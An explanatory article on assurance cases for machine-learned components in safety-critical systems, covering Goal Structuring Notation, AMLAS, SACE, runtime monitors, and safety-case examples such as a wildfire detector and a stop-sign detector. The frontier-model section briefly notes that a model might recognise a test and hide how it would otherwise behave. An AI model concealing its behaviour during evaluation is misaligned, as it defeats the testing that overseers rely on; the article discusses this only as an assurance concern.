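# Assurance Cases for AI Components in Safety-Critical Systems

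## What a safety case is and why machine learning complicates it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft write safety cases, and regulators or other independent reviewers examine them before the system enters service and again as it changes. The practice developed for machines whose behaviour engineers had designed and could explain. Some of those machines now contain software that learned from examples to recognise a pedestrian, a tumour or a hand near a blade, and the older way of making the case must be adapted for that software.

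### Claim, argument and evidence

A much-cited definition comes from Defence Standard 00-056, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), which applies to suppliers of military equipment. It defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case that a system is safe "for a given ...". A safety case for using a forklift in a warehouse therefore does not cover using it in a school playground. "Safe" means free from unacceptable or intolerable harm, not from all harm. In British practice, the usual test is whether a risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The people responsible must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the risk is intolerable, they must reduce it whatever the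 cost.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) uses "assurance case" for any reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a system will operate as intended in a defined setting. Safety cases, which concern acceptable safety, and security cases are both types of assurance case.

Every safety case has claims, evidence and an argument. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the vehicle stops within 40 metres from 50 km/h on a dry road". Evidence is anything that bears on whether the claim is true, such as a test report, a calculation or a record of years in service. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, usually through smaller claims. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) identifies the explicit argument as the main novelty, since older standards essentially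 list the evidence to produce without explaining why it is enough. Rushby adds that the argument cannot amount to proof because engineers have limited time to explore a potentially endless set of circumstances, so most steps support their conclusion strongly without guaranteeing it.

ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, part of the UK Ministry of Defence's online guidance for its project teams, ranks kinds of support by strength, with formal proof and repeatable measurement first, then statistical analysis, then independent review, and indirect grounds such as staff competence last. The Ministry also asks suppliers for diverse evidence, so that one faulty test does not undermine the whole case, and for engineering work that could uncover counter-evidence.

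A safety case includes more than the document usually called by that name. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) distinguishes the case from the report, which summarises it at a given moment. The case itself starts with the first requirements and grows until the equipment leaves service. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, make the same point with aircraft engines, which are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development, so the tests before release are only one part of the argument.

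### A small case in Goal Structuring Notation

A safety case can be written in ordinary prose, but gaps are hard to see in a long prose argument. Researchers at the University of York devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s to show the structure of the argument in a diagram. In an invented example, a robot arm packs boxes inside a marked cell on a factory floor, and a laser scanner stops the arm when anything crosses the cell's boundary. A small part of this system's safety case has five claims, which GSN calls goals.

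| Element | Drawn as | Text in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal G1 | rectangle | The robot cell is acceptably safe to operate in the packing hall. |
| Context C1 | rectangle with rounded ends | Description of the packing hall: layout, lighting, staff, speed of the arm |
| Strategy S1 | parallelogram | Argument over each hazard on the list |
| Assumption A1 | oval marked "A" | The list of hazards is complete. |
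| Goal G2 | rectangle | The risk of the arm striking a person is as low as reasonably practicable. |
| Goal G3 | rectangle with a hollow diamond below | The risk of a falling load is as low as reasonably practicable. |
| Justification J1 | oval marked "J" | Stopping the arm is a recognised protective measure for cells of this type. |
| Goal G4 | rectangle | The scanner detects every person who crosses the boundary. |
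| Goal G5 | rectangle | The arm halts before a person who has crossed the boundary can reach it. |
| Solutions Sn1, Sn2 | circles | Scanner test report; record of stopping times |

Two kinds of arrow join the boxes. A solid-headed arrow means "supported by". These arrows run from G1 through the strategy S1 to G2 and G3, from G2 to G4 and G5, and from G4 and G5 to their solutions, the GSN term for references to evidence. A hollow-headed arrow means "in the context of", and these arrows attach C1 to G1, A1 to S1 and J1 to G2. The diamond under G3 marks it as a claim that the author has left undeveloped for now. No chain of arrows may loop back, because a claim would then support itself.

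G4 and G5 can both be true while G2 is false, although the diagram presents them as sufficient for G2. A technician who is already inside the cell when the arm restarts has crossed no boundary since the restart, so the arm can strike her while G4 and G5 both hold. A reviewer who checks each box against its evidence would still pass them all. ASEMS warns that omissions are harder to find than errors in what is on the page, and that a poorly applied diagram can give an unrealistic impression of rigour. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group also states that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. The diagram does give the reviewer a specific inference to challenge.

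### From Windscale to goal-setting rules

Safety cases spread mostly after disasters. In 1957 a plutonium production reactor at Windscale in north-west England caught fire, which led to Britain's first nuclear installations law and a nuclear inspectorate (NEI Magazine, *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*). The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* consolidated the early legislation, and *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates the first adoption of safety cases to that year. Operators still hold their licences under the 1965 Act, and ONR, the nuclear regulator, requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

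The chemical industry followed after an explosion at Flixborough in 1974, which killed 28 workers, and a release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy in 1976. The offshore oil industry followed only after the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea exploded in July 1988, killing 167 people. The government accepted all 106 recommendations from Lord Cullen's inquiry. In *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, Barrell (1992), then head of the new offshore regulator, explains how the resulting regime went further than the rules for chemical plants. A chemical plant only had to supply certain information in its safety report, whereas an offshore operator had to demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate, and the regulator had to accept the demonstration.

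Writing a safety case forced some operators to examine their own platforms properly. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) describes one operator that moved its living quarters to a separate structure at the end of a 70-metre bridge, and another that found long stretches of pressure relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million fixing the problem. Reportable offshore accidents in Britain fell by more than 75% within a decade, according to Rushby. Safety cases were not the only reason for the fall. By Barrell's account, the government was also raising the regulator's budget from £13 million to £35 million, and the regulator planned to grow from about 100 staff to about 400. Railways adopted safety cases after accidents of their own, and high-rise housing did so after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

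These regimes reflect a choice between prescribing measures and setting goals. Wilkinson contrasts two British laws from the 1960s. One forbade anyone to use a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. This is a prescriptive rule, which an inspector can check off. The other law said "Every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced", which set a goal and left the employer to work out which parts were dangerous and how to fence them. Under a safety case regime, the regulator sets the goal, and the operator proposes the means and argues for them. Once the regulator has accepted the case, operating in any other way is an offence.

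Prescriptive rules can work well. The power press rules, enforced by inspectors, had a reputation for cutting accidents dramatically. But a checklist is based on past accidents, and it goes out of date quickly where technology changes fast. That was part of the reason the 2005 issue of Defence Standard 00-56 replaced mandated processes with explicit arguments, a change described in Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*. The drawback is that somebody has to judge each argument on its merits, and a safety case can become mere paperwork, a danger made widely known by the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006.

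### How engineers assure conventional safety software

The packing hall scanner's software is a few pages of code, and engineers have a settled way of showing that it is fit for its job. They start with a hazard, which is a state of the system that can lead to harm. Here, the hazard is that the arm moves while a person is within reach. They derive a system safety requirement from it, that the arm must stop within a third of a second of anyone crossing the boundary. They then turn this into a requirement precise enough to program, that the software must open the stop relay within 20 milliseconds if the scanner measures a distance shorter than the stored boundary on two successive sweeps. A programmer writes the code, a second person reviews it, and testers check it against the requirement.

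Traceability links the items in the chain by recording which corresponds to which. The UK Ministry of Defence requires it in both directions between each safety requirement and its source, and warns that losing it can undermine the whole safety case. Developers of airborne software for civil aviation follow a guideline called DO-178C, and Rushby's account of the reasoning behind one part of it shows why traceability must run both ways. Reviewers check downwards to establish that the software requirements include everything the system requires, and upwards to establish that they include nothing else.

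The amount of this work required depends on what a failure could do. The 1993 edition of the aviation guideline sorts software into five levels, from A, for the most severe consequences, to E. Developers must meet 66 objectives, such as particular reviews, tests and documents, for Level A, 65 for Level B, 57 for Level C and 28 for Level D. Some objectives require checkers who are independent of the development team. Industrial machinery has a comparable scale of safety integrity levels (SILs), from 1 to 4. Such levels measure rigour, and the UK Ministry of Defence explains the related idea of design integrity as the rigour of the development process, used in place of an absolute probability of failure. Software fails because somebody made a mistake, not because it wears out at a measurable rate as a relay does, so stricter levels require a more thorough search for mistakes.

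The best evidence on whether more rigour produces safer software is aviation's safety record. In 2015, Rushby reported that no serious aeroplane incident had been traced to faulty software, although some had been traced to faulty requirements that the software carried out. He adds that this record validates the guideline only for systems and methods like those of the past. Developers of anything new have to explain why their evidence is sufficient, and DO-178C itself mentions an assurance case as one way to do so.

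### What a learned component is

The scanner detects that something has crossed the line but cannot distinguish a trolley from a person, so the arm halts for every passing trolley. Suppose the plant's managers, tired of these stops, replace the scanner with a camera and software meant to stop the arm only for people. That software is a learned component, meaning its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules someone wrote.

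The most common method is supervised learning. Engineers gather thousands of images of the hall, and people label each one "person" or "no person". *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) represents the training set as a list of pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an image and each y its label, and assumes that an unknown function f gives the right label for every image. Training searches for another function, h, that comes close to f. This function h is the model, and it has many adjustable values called parameters. A loss function measures how far the model's answers are from the labels, and the training program changes the parameters little by little to reduce the loss.

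A model could score perfectly on the training set by memorising it and still be useless in the hall. It has to generalise, which means performing well on images outside the training set. To estimate how well it does this, developers keep some labelled images out of training as test data, then count the model's mistakes on them. Paterson and colleagues deal mainly with models that are fully trained before they go into service. A model that went on learning in service would be harder to make a safety case for, because it would keep changing.

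### Where the chain breaks

Replacing the scanner with a camera does not change the top of the conventional chain. The hazard is the same, and the arm must still stop before it can strike anyone. The difficulty is one level down, where the engineer has to write a requirement precise enough to program. The scanner's requirement was a comparison between two distances, but for the camera she would have to define "person" in terms of pixel values, and a single high-definition frame has over six million of them. The definition would also have to cover people who are kneeling, half hidden by a pallet or carrying a box in front of their face. The plant turned to machine learning because nobody can write such a definition.

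Paterson and colleagues write that developers typically replace detailed specifications with representative data sets, from which the model learns its behaviour. But a data set specifies behaviour only by example, and no set of examples can cover everything a camera might see in an open setting. If none of the images shows a person kneeling, no document records that kneeling people count as people, and a reviewer has no written specification in which to notice the omission.

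Reviewing the implementation does not work either. A programmer can read the code that loads the model and multiplies its numbers together, and trace it to requirements in the usual way. But the parameters determine who counts as a person, and no reviewer can point to the ones that deal with kneeling. The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges in its notes on machine learning that it may not be possible to trace requirements through to the software, in which case the supplier must preserve the intent of the requirement and offer an alternative argument that it has been met.

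Engineers can still test a machine-learned component, but they have to interpret the results differently. When the scanner software fails a test, an engineer finds the faulty line and fixes it. If the camera model finds 998 of the 1,000 people in the test images, no faulty line explains the two misses, and further training may fix them but introduce errors on images the model used to get right. Claim G4, that the device detects every person who crosses the boundary, is now false. The plant can only claim a detection rate under stated conditions, so G2 depends on a component known to fail sometimes. The failures may not be random, either. If both misses were workers in grey overalls against a grey wall, the detector is unreliable for those workers every day.

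How much an error matters depends on what surrounds the model. In Paterson and colleagues' example of a road-sign detector, overlooking a stop sign can send a car into a junction at speed. Reading a sign correctly but misjudging its location can be as bad, if the sign applies only to traffic leaving a motorway and the car brakes hard on the main carriageway. Both mistakes add to the model's error rate, but only an analysis of the whole vehicle shows which of them can kill, and how often.

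Opinions differ on how far machine learning departs from conventional software assurance. Paterson and colleagues hold that the established software methods do not apply to learned components, and they offer a separate method, AMLAS. The Ministry of Defence keeps its existing framework and allows exceptions within it. The difference in specification is easy to overstate, since faulty requirements were already the weak point in aviation software. The loss of the link between requirement and implementation is a new kind of problem. It also complicates the use of integrity levels, because much of the rigour they demand consists of tracing and reviewing that link. Learned components also lack the decades of safe flight that help justify confidence in conventional software, so their safety cases must rely more on explicit argument.

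### The layers of a case

An argument about the camera model alone cannot show that the packing hall is safe, so the safety case needs several layers. Habli and colleagues connect an argument about the whole system and its hazards to one about the model and its data, and they tie both to ethical questions such as privacy and fairness. In the system argument, the plant claims that the camera, a slower arm, a fence and an emergency stop together keep the risk acceptable even though the camera sometimes misses someone. The model argument covers the model's requirements, data and tests.

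People are a separate layer wherever the safety case depends on them, such as the technician who must check that the cell is empty before she restarts the arm. The last layer is the organisation that trains her, approves each new version of the model and investigates near misses. The layers depend on one another. If the model's tests used images from a well-lit hall, the argument for the component relies on good light, so someone in the organisation must be responsible for replacing the lamps.

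## The claim about the whole system

The top claim of a safety case has to specify a system, a use and an environment, so "the camera model is safe" is incomplete. The model outputs labels, which can cause harm only when other equipment acts on them. The same mistakes could be harmless with a slow robot arm behind a fence but deadly with a fast, unfenced one.

The claim also depends on who is making it. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), a component supplier claims only certain safety properties of the component. The manufacturer claims acceptable safety for the system's intended use, and the company operating the system claims it for the actual use on its site. A manufacturer can build on its supplier's case, but has to show that the supplier's assumptions, such as good light in the packing hall, hold.

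### Safe, accurate and reliable

Accuracy is how often a component's output is right, and reliability is how consistently it works as intended. Safety is different from both. A version of the camera model that reports a person in every frame is wrong almost all the time, but the arm never moves and so never strikes anyone. The version that misses workers in grey overalls is dangerous, even though it could be right in 99.8% of frames and run for years without a fault.

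A false alarm can also be dangerous, depending on the system. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes a driverless car that stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who is not there. The driver behind does not expect the stop and may hit the car.

Habli and colleagues give a hospital example. Researchers used reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions earn the highest reward, to recommend treatment for sepsis. One of the drugs was a vasopressor, which raises blood pressure, and a sudden change of dose can harm the patient. The learned policy recommended a large change in 35% of cases, whereas clinicians treating the same patients had made one in 3%. The researchers then changed the model's inputs and added a penalty to its loss function:

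λ · max(|ΔV| − 0.75, 0)

Here ΔV is the change in dose from one step to the next, in micrograms per kilogram per minute, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Changes up to 0.75 incur no penalty, and above that the penalty grows with the size of the change. After retraining, the policy recommended a large change in 8% of cases. The comparison used past cases, so it is evidence only about recommendations, not patient outcomes. Still, the original training objective did not represent this hazard, and someone who knew the clinical risk had to add it.

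### The four modules of the BIG argument

Habli and colleagues call their structure the BIG argument, for "balanced, integrated and grounded". It has four types of module, each a self-contained part of a larger GSN argument. An ethics module is at the top, supported by one or more system modules. A navigation aid for aircraft, for example, might need one system module for the equipment on the ground and another for the equipment on board. Each system module rests on modules for the purpose-specific or general-purpose models inside the system.

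The ethics module uses a set of argument patterns called PRAISE (Principles-based Ethics Assurance), which start from four principles of medical ethics: do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy and be just. The top claim is based on justice and states that benefits, tolerable residual risks and tolerable limits on autonomy are shared equitably among everyone affected. To support it, the developer must first argue separately that the system brings benefits, causes no unjustified harm and does not unduly restrict anyone, and then justify the trade-offs between these. The case must also rule out some distributions altogether, such as one in which a group bears risk but gets no benefit, and show that the system does not entrench existing inequalities.

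One example is a robot that helps people with limited movement to dress at home. It monitors the user while they are partly undressed, controls the curtains and heating, and connects to a support team. Closer monitoring could bring help sooner after an accident, but it would reduce the user's privacy. An assurance case limited to physical harm would always favour more monitoring.

Including ethics in a safety case has a practical purpose, because the developer cannot count staff as a safeguard if they are not free to disagree with a machine. But the evidence for ethical claims is weak. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements, and no test can show whether risk is distributed equitably the way a stopwatch can show whether an arm stops in time.

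The system module covers hazards, the design of the whole system and the people around it. The purpose-specific module sits below it and must use the AMLAS method to establish that a model satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in the defined environment. The general-purpose module is for models whose developers had no particular final system in mind.

### The system argument, claim by claim

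The BIG argument uses SACE, a method for autonomous systems, for its system module. Hawkins and colleagues start with claim G0, that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. They leave the safety case's author to define "sufficiently safe" and defend that definition. They divide G0 into G1, that the system is sufficiently safe inside its defined operating context, and G7, that it remains so outside that context.

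The operating context includes the tasks the system performs by itself, the operating domain and the scenarios it may meet there. For a robot that delivers packages around an office, the developer might specify that people load the packages and the robot only drives. The domain description has to be detailed enough to expose hazards. For example, "walls" is too coarse if some are translucent, because a laser sensor may not detect the translucent ones.

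G3, which supports G1, is the claim that the design sufficiently mitigates every hazardous scenario. A hazardous scenario combines what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and a decision. When there may be an object in the delivery robot's path, analysts consider whether the object is there, whether the robot has registered it, and whether the robot carries on, slows down, changes path or stops. If the robot carries on at full speed towards a real object, it will collide with it even if it has registered the object correctly, so correct perception is not enough to make the robot safe. Stopping may also be hazardous if the robot then blocks the way.

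G4 is the claim that developers have designed the system to satisfy its safe operating concept, a set of safety requirements on the system's externally visible behaviour. For example, a car must keep enough distance to react if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. Requirements on the brakes come later, once there is a design. The concept can also restrict operation after a fault. A passenger shuttle that has lost its long-range sensors might continue at low speed to a safe place, using its short-range sensors.

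Below G4, the argument repeats at each level of the design, from the whole system down to its components. The developer must show that the design at that level meets each safety requirement (G5), either with direct evidence (G8) or by passing the requirement down to the next level (G9). The developer must also show that they have managed any hazardous failures the design itself introduces (G6). G6 is a separate claim because a design can meet every listed requirement and still be dangerous in another way. In one example, a shuttle uses cameras to judge its distance from the footpath, and it may drive too close to pedestrians in strong, low sunlight because the cameras work badly.

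G7 requires the developer to show that the system can recognise when it is leaving its operating domain, that it stays safe while crossing the boundary, and that it has a strategy for keeping risk low once outside. Recognition is often indirect. A car with a limit on rainfall may rely on the rain sensor that controls its automatic wipers. Its designers treat the wipers' switch to rapid as the boundary, after checking that this happens below the limit. Other boundaries are vague, as when rain turns to sleet and then to snow around a farm robot built for rain only. The strategy for keeping risk low depends on the system. A submersible that has sunk too deep can rise, but a car cannot change the weather and may have to stop or hand over to a human, which requires a separate argument.

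G7 will usually have weaker support than G1. Hawkins and colleagues concede that developers can analyse only the outside conditions they can imagine.

### How safe is sufficiently safe?

Developers commonly use one of three tests of acceptable risk. The first is ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which requires them to reduce risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The second comes from ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, which defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. A risk is unreasonable if society's moral standards make it unacceptable in its context. The third compares the machine with a competent human doing the same job.

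People disagree about which human to use in the human comparison. Hawkins and colleagues report that a UK Law Commission public consultation on driverless cars offered three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, or safer than the average driver. None won a majority. (The benchmark that the law eventually adopted is covered with the other legal requirements.) Another proposal is to judge a car in specific scenarios instead of by its overall average, so that a good average cannot hide a high risk to particular people.

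An invented example shows how the tests can give different results. On one type of route, buses with human drivers seriously injure ten people per 100 million kilometres, two of them cyclists. A driverless shuttle seriously injures six over the same distance, five of them cyclists. Fitting a second type of sensor would cost £400,000 over that distance and prevent two of the six injuries, one of them to a cyclist.

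- Without the sensor, the shuttle beats human drivers overall. It fails ALARP, because the operator could hardly call £200,000 per serious injury grossly disproportionate.
- With the sensor, the shuttle injures four people. If no other affordable measure exists and the risk to any one cyclist is below the intolerable level, it now passes ALARP as well.
- All four of those people are cyclists, twice as many as human drivers injure. A society that objects to making passengers safer at the expense of cyclists could still judge the risk unreasonable.

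The developer would have to address the cyclists explicitly under either the PRAISE justice claim or a scenario-by-scenario comparison. The choice of test is therefore part of the argument, and the case should identify who made that choice. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the engineers who judge a car's risk acceptable are usually not the people exposed to it.

### The wildfire alert

Comparison with an existing service can provide figures where no human benchmark is available. *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) considers a system of eight small satellites that would watch for fires in Oregon. A neural network on each satellite examines the images and sends a short text alert to the ground. An alert is about 5 kilobytes and an image about 20 megabytes, so the satellites can send alerts first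 and images later.

The benchmark was FIRMS, an existing NASA fire information service. The system's safety assessment identified two hazards: the emergency services could miss a wildfire, or they could respond to a false alarm. It derived four requirements from these hazards.

| Hazard | Requirement on the alert service | Performance of FIRMS |
|---|---|---|
| Missed fire | Locate an active fire within 200 m of its true position | Precision of 375 m or 1 km, depending on the instrument |
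| Missed fire | Inform the emergency services within 3 hours of the fire starting | 3 hours from observation, after a wait of up to 2 days for a satellite to pass |
| Missed fire | Identify 95% of the active fires captured by the instrument in the area | Misses 5% |
| False alert | Raise no more false alerts than FIRMS | Average of 52 a month |

None of these requirements mentions machine learning, and they would apply equally to a conventional detector. The team made the neural network partly responsible for three of them. The exception was the three-hour limit, which depends mainly on how often a satellite passes and how quickly the message reaches the fire service.

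A 5% miss rate would be alarming in the packing hall, but it is easier to defend here because responders also have other sources, such as observers on the ground. The limit of 52 false alerts a month is harder to defend. That is the average for the whole United States, where FIRMS detects about 5,000 fires a month. Applying the same limit to Oregon alone allows far more false alerts per real fire.

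Hawkins and colleagues then had a separate team collect images to challenge the network. The network failed on every urban image, with many false detections, and on only one of the others, where it misplaced a fire. The case therefore has to exclude urban areas from the network's use. That makes the claim more accurate, but a fire in those areas could threaten many people, so the wider system must cover them in some other way.

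In simulated passes over Oregon, the network made 921 detections. The testers could not check these against FIRMS because its images came from a different time of day, so they judged the detections by eye under three sets of rules. The generous rules produced no false alerts, the moderate rules 27 and the strict rules 96. Missed fires stayed below 1% under all three, well within the requirement. The strict count of false alerts was nearly double the monthly allowance, so whether the network met that limit depended on the rules. The network had not yet flown on the satellites, and the case for the whole alert system was separate work.

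### Monitors and fallbacks

If a fire detector misses a fire, somebody on the ground may still report it. A flight control function has no such outside help, so its designers have to build a safeguard against its failure into the aircraft. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) compare several designs in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*. In the simplest, the learned component has no safeguard and has to meet every safety requirement by itself. They consider this design unlikely to be acceptable for anything beyond minimal safety requirements, and they knew of no broadly accepted way to determine a learned component's failure rate.

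A better arrangement adds a runtime monitor and a conventional fallback. The monitor checks each command from the learned component against fixed limits. If a command falls outside them, the monitor disconnects the component and the fallback takes over. For a drone stabilised by a learned component, Habli and colleagues suggest a monitor that blocks commands for unexpectedly large changes of direction before they reach the propellers.

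The developer can then apply the most rigour where it is easiest to achieve. The monitor could be simple software developed to aviation's Level A, while the complex function meets the less demanding Level C. Similarly, conventional practice allows a Level A primary function with a Level C backup, but Fenn and colleagues suggest reversing the levels when the primary is a learned component.

The benefit depends on how often the monitor fails at the same moment as the component:

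P(undetected dangerous output) = P(component fails) × P(monitor misses it, given that the component has failed)

Suppose the component gives a dangerous output once in 1,000 uses. If the monitor misses one in 1,000 of those outputs, a dangerous output gets through once in a million uses. But suppose fog causes most of the component's failures and also blinds the monitor, so that the monitor misses half of the dangerous outputs. The rate is then one in 2,000, only half what it would be without the monitor. Testing the monitor by itself in clear weather would not reveal this.

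Shared failures are a serious risk for learned components. The SACE guidance requires diversity between redundant parts because identical parts have identical limitations. If two systems for detecting people are trained on the same images, and none of those images shows anyone kneeling, both may miss a kneeling technician. Using different teams or specifications helps, although diversity is hard to achieve in any software.

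A monitor also needs something to check against. Limits on a propeller command are easy to write down, but an image classifier, as Habli and colleagues note, usually has no ground truth at run time, meaning no independent record of what is in front of the camera. If a monitor could reliably detect whether a person was present, the plant could use it in place of the classifier. Monitors for perception therefore tend to check for signs of trouble. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) build their monitor template from guards on the environment, on the health of the component and on its behaviour. An environmental guard could stop the arm when the hall becomes too dark for the camera, but it would not help if the classifier missed a person in good light. Adding more checks may catch more errors, but it also makes the monitor more complex and harder to verify.

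The fallback also has to be safe. This is easy in the packing hall, where the arm can stop, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Fenn and colleagues observe that a monitor that only disconnects a function suits cases where losing the function is less serious than getting a wrong output from it.

### General-purpose models as components

So far the learned component has had one job, but some developers now build systems around general-purpose models, such as large language models, that were not trained for a particular product. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) identifies several consequences for the safety case. Developers discover what such a model can do after training it, so the list of hazards may grow during testing and even in service. Many tasks have no stable right answer to test against, so developers have to argue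 that the system is no worse than whatever it replaces. The supplier may also update the model without the system owner's agreement, and evidence about the old version may not hold for the new one.

In a car, a vision-language-action model takes in camera images and the user's instructions in ordinary language, and produces driving actions. An instruction such as "reverse" can be reasonable in an empty car park but deadly when a child is behind the car. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) extends the car industry's usual hazard analysis to cover such instructions. For each of nine driving situations, including overtaking, changing lanes and reversing, the paper describes what happens if the car obeys a dangerous instruction and the expected outcome of a safe one.

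The results serve as evidence in two argument patterns, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones. A developer needs both, since a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first. Yu and colleagues justify the second partly by the need to reach the destination without too many penalty points in the simulator. A stronger reason on a real road is that refusing a passenger's request to pull over could itself cause harm.

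The example applies the patterns to SimLingo, a camera-only driving model that runs in the CARLA simulator. The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, and the claim's stated context includes the simulator. The example therefore shows how to organise an assurance case but does not support a claim about public roads.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, have begun to write safety cases for a model before anyone has fixed its use. Habli and colleagues call this upstream safety, in contrast to the downstream safety of a particular product. In their version of the argument, the developer argues for each of the model's dangerous capabilities either that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls sufficiently reduce the risk. Google DeepMind, for instance, defines capability levels at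 which a model could pose severe risks, including by helping with biological weapons.

Claims about a model's capabilities leave out its use because some capabilities are worrying in any application. Habli and colleagues compare such capabilities to a common cause failure, a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once. But they also argue that these claims still assume a context without stating it. A model that explains how to make a pathogen does no harm until someone with bad intentions and the necessary resources acts on the explanation, so a claim about that capability already contains assumptions about society.

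An upstream case cannot replace a downstream one. Proof that a model would not help someone build a bomb is not evidence that a car using the model will brake for a cyclist. But some upstream claims do matter to the car manufacturer. If a model can recognise a test and hide how it would otherwise behave, good test-track results are weaker evidence of how the car will drive in traffic.

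## Requirements and data for the learned component

The safety argument for the whole system ends in safety requirements for each component. For a learned component, developers can continue the argument with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York for building the safety case alongside the model. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues set out the first version in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), and Paterson and colleagues updated it in a 2025 journal article. Each of the method's six stages adds a claim to the safety case.

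| Stage | Claim it adds | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it, in the defined environment. | The claims from the later stages |
| 2. Requirements | The requirements written for the model preserve the intent of those safety requirements, and the model satisfies them. | Expert review or simulation, then the tests in stage 5 |
| 3. Data | The data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient. | Checks of the data against written data requirements |
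| 4. Learning | The way the developers built the model is sufficient. | Development log and internal tests |
| 5. Verification | The model satisfies each requirement on data its developers have not seen. | Independent tests, sometimes formal proof |
| 6. Deployment | The component still satisfies its safety requirements once installed. | Integration tests and monitoring |

Developers usually go through the stages more than once. If the model fails in fog during the stage 5 tests, they may have to collect more images taken in fog or reconsider the model's requirements.

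Stage 1 of AMLAS includes an explicit assumption that the system's safety engineers have identified the right requirements for the component. AMLAS does not test this assumption, so a component can have a flawless AMLAS case and still meet the wrong requirements.

### A stop-sign detector

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a driverless car that must obey stop signs on UK roads. The engineers start by deciding how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. Dividing this by the number of stop signs the car will meet over that distance gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The camera takes many pictures of each sign, so the engineers then work out how many of these frames must contain a detection before the car's decision software will act. They also work out how far from the sign the car must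 be at that point, given its top speed and its brakes on a bad road surface. The result is three safety requirements for the detector:

- **SR1:** It detects any stop sign on the car's planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- **SR2:** The probability that it reports a stop sign where none exists is below 1% in each frame.
- **SR3:** It places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

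The example gives no figures for the steps in between, so a reviewer could not check that 95% follows from the number of signs the car may miss.

SR2 also allows more false detections than it seems to. At 10 frames a second, a 1% chance per frame allows one false stop sign every ten seconds on average, so the decision software has to ignore isolated detections. This removes random errors but not ones that persist from frame to frame. The article's examples of things a detector might mistake for a stop sign are trees and advertising boards, and a board that looks like a stop sign in one frame will probably look like one in the next.

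### From safety requirements to a single score

In stage 2, developers turn the safety requirements into quantities they can measure on the model's output. A detector of this kind draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a label and a confidence score. Testers compare these boxes with boxes that people have drawn by hand. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, give the standard measures:

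- **Intersection over union (IoU)** is the area where the two boxes overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. Testers commonly count a detection as correct if its IoU reaches 0.5 or 0.7.
- **Precision** is the number of correct detections divided by the number of all detections.
- **Recall** is the number of correct detections divided by the number of real objects.
- **Average precision (AP)** is ∫₀¹ P(R) dR, the area under a curve that plots precision P against recall R. Each point on the curve comes from a different cut-off for the confidence score. A lower cut-off usually finds more signs but raises more false alarms.
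- **Mean average precision (mAP)** is the mean of AP over all classes of object.

The model's performance requirement, MLR1, is a mean average precision of at least 0.90 in detecting stop signs. AMLAS also demands robustness requirements, which concern how well the model keeps up its performance as conditions vary. Here, MLR2 requires the model to satisfy MLR1 over the following ranges:

| Feature | Range |
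|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | none, 0°, 30°, 60° |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration of the sign | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe |

Paterson and colleagues argue that the single score reflects all three safety requirements because it combines recall, precision and location, provided the developer can justify 0.90 as the threshold. This threshold is difficult to justify. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the stop signs in the test frames with no false alarms, but misses the other 10% at every cut-off. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.9 and 0 beyond that, so its average precision is exactly 0.90. It meets MLR1 but cannot meet SR1, which requires detection in 95% of frames.

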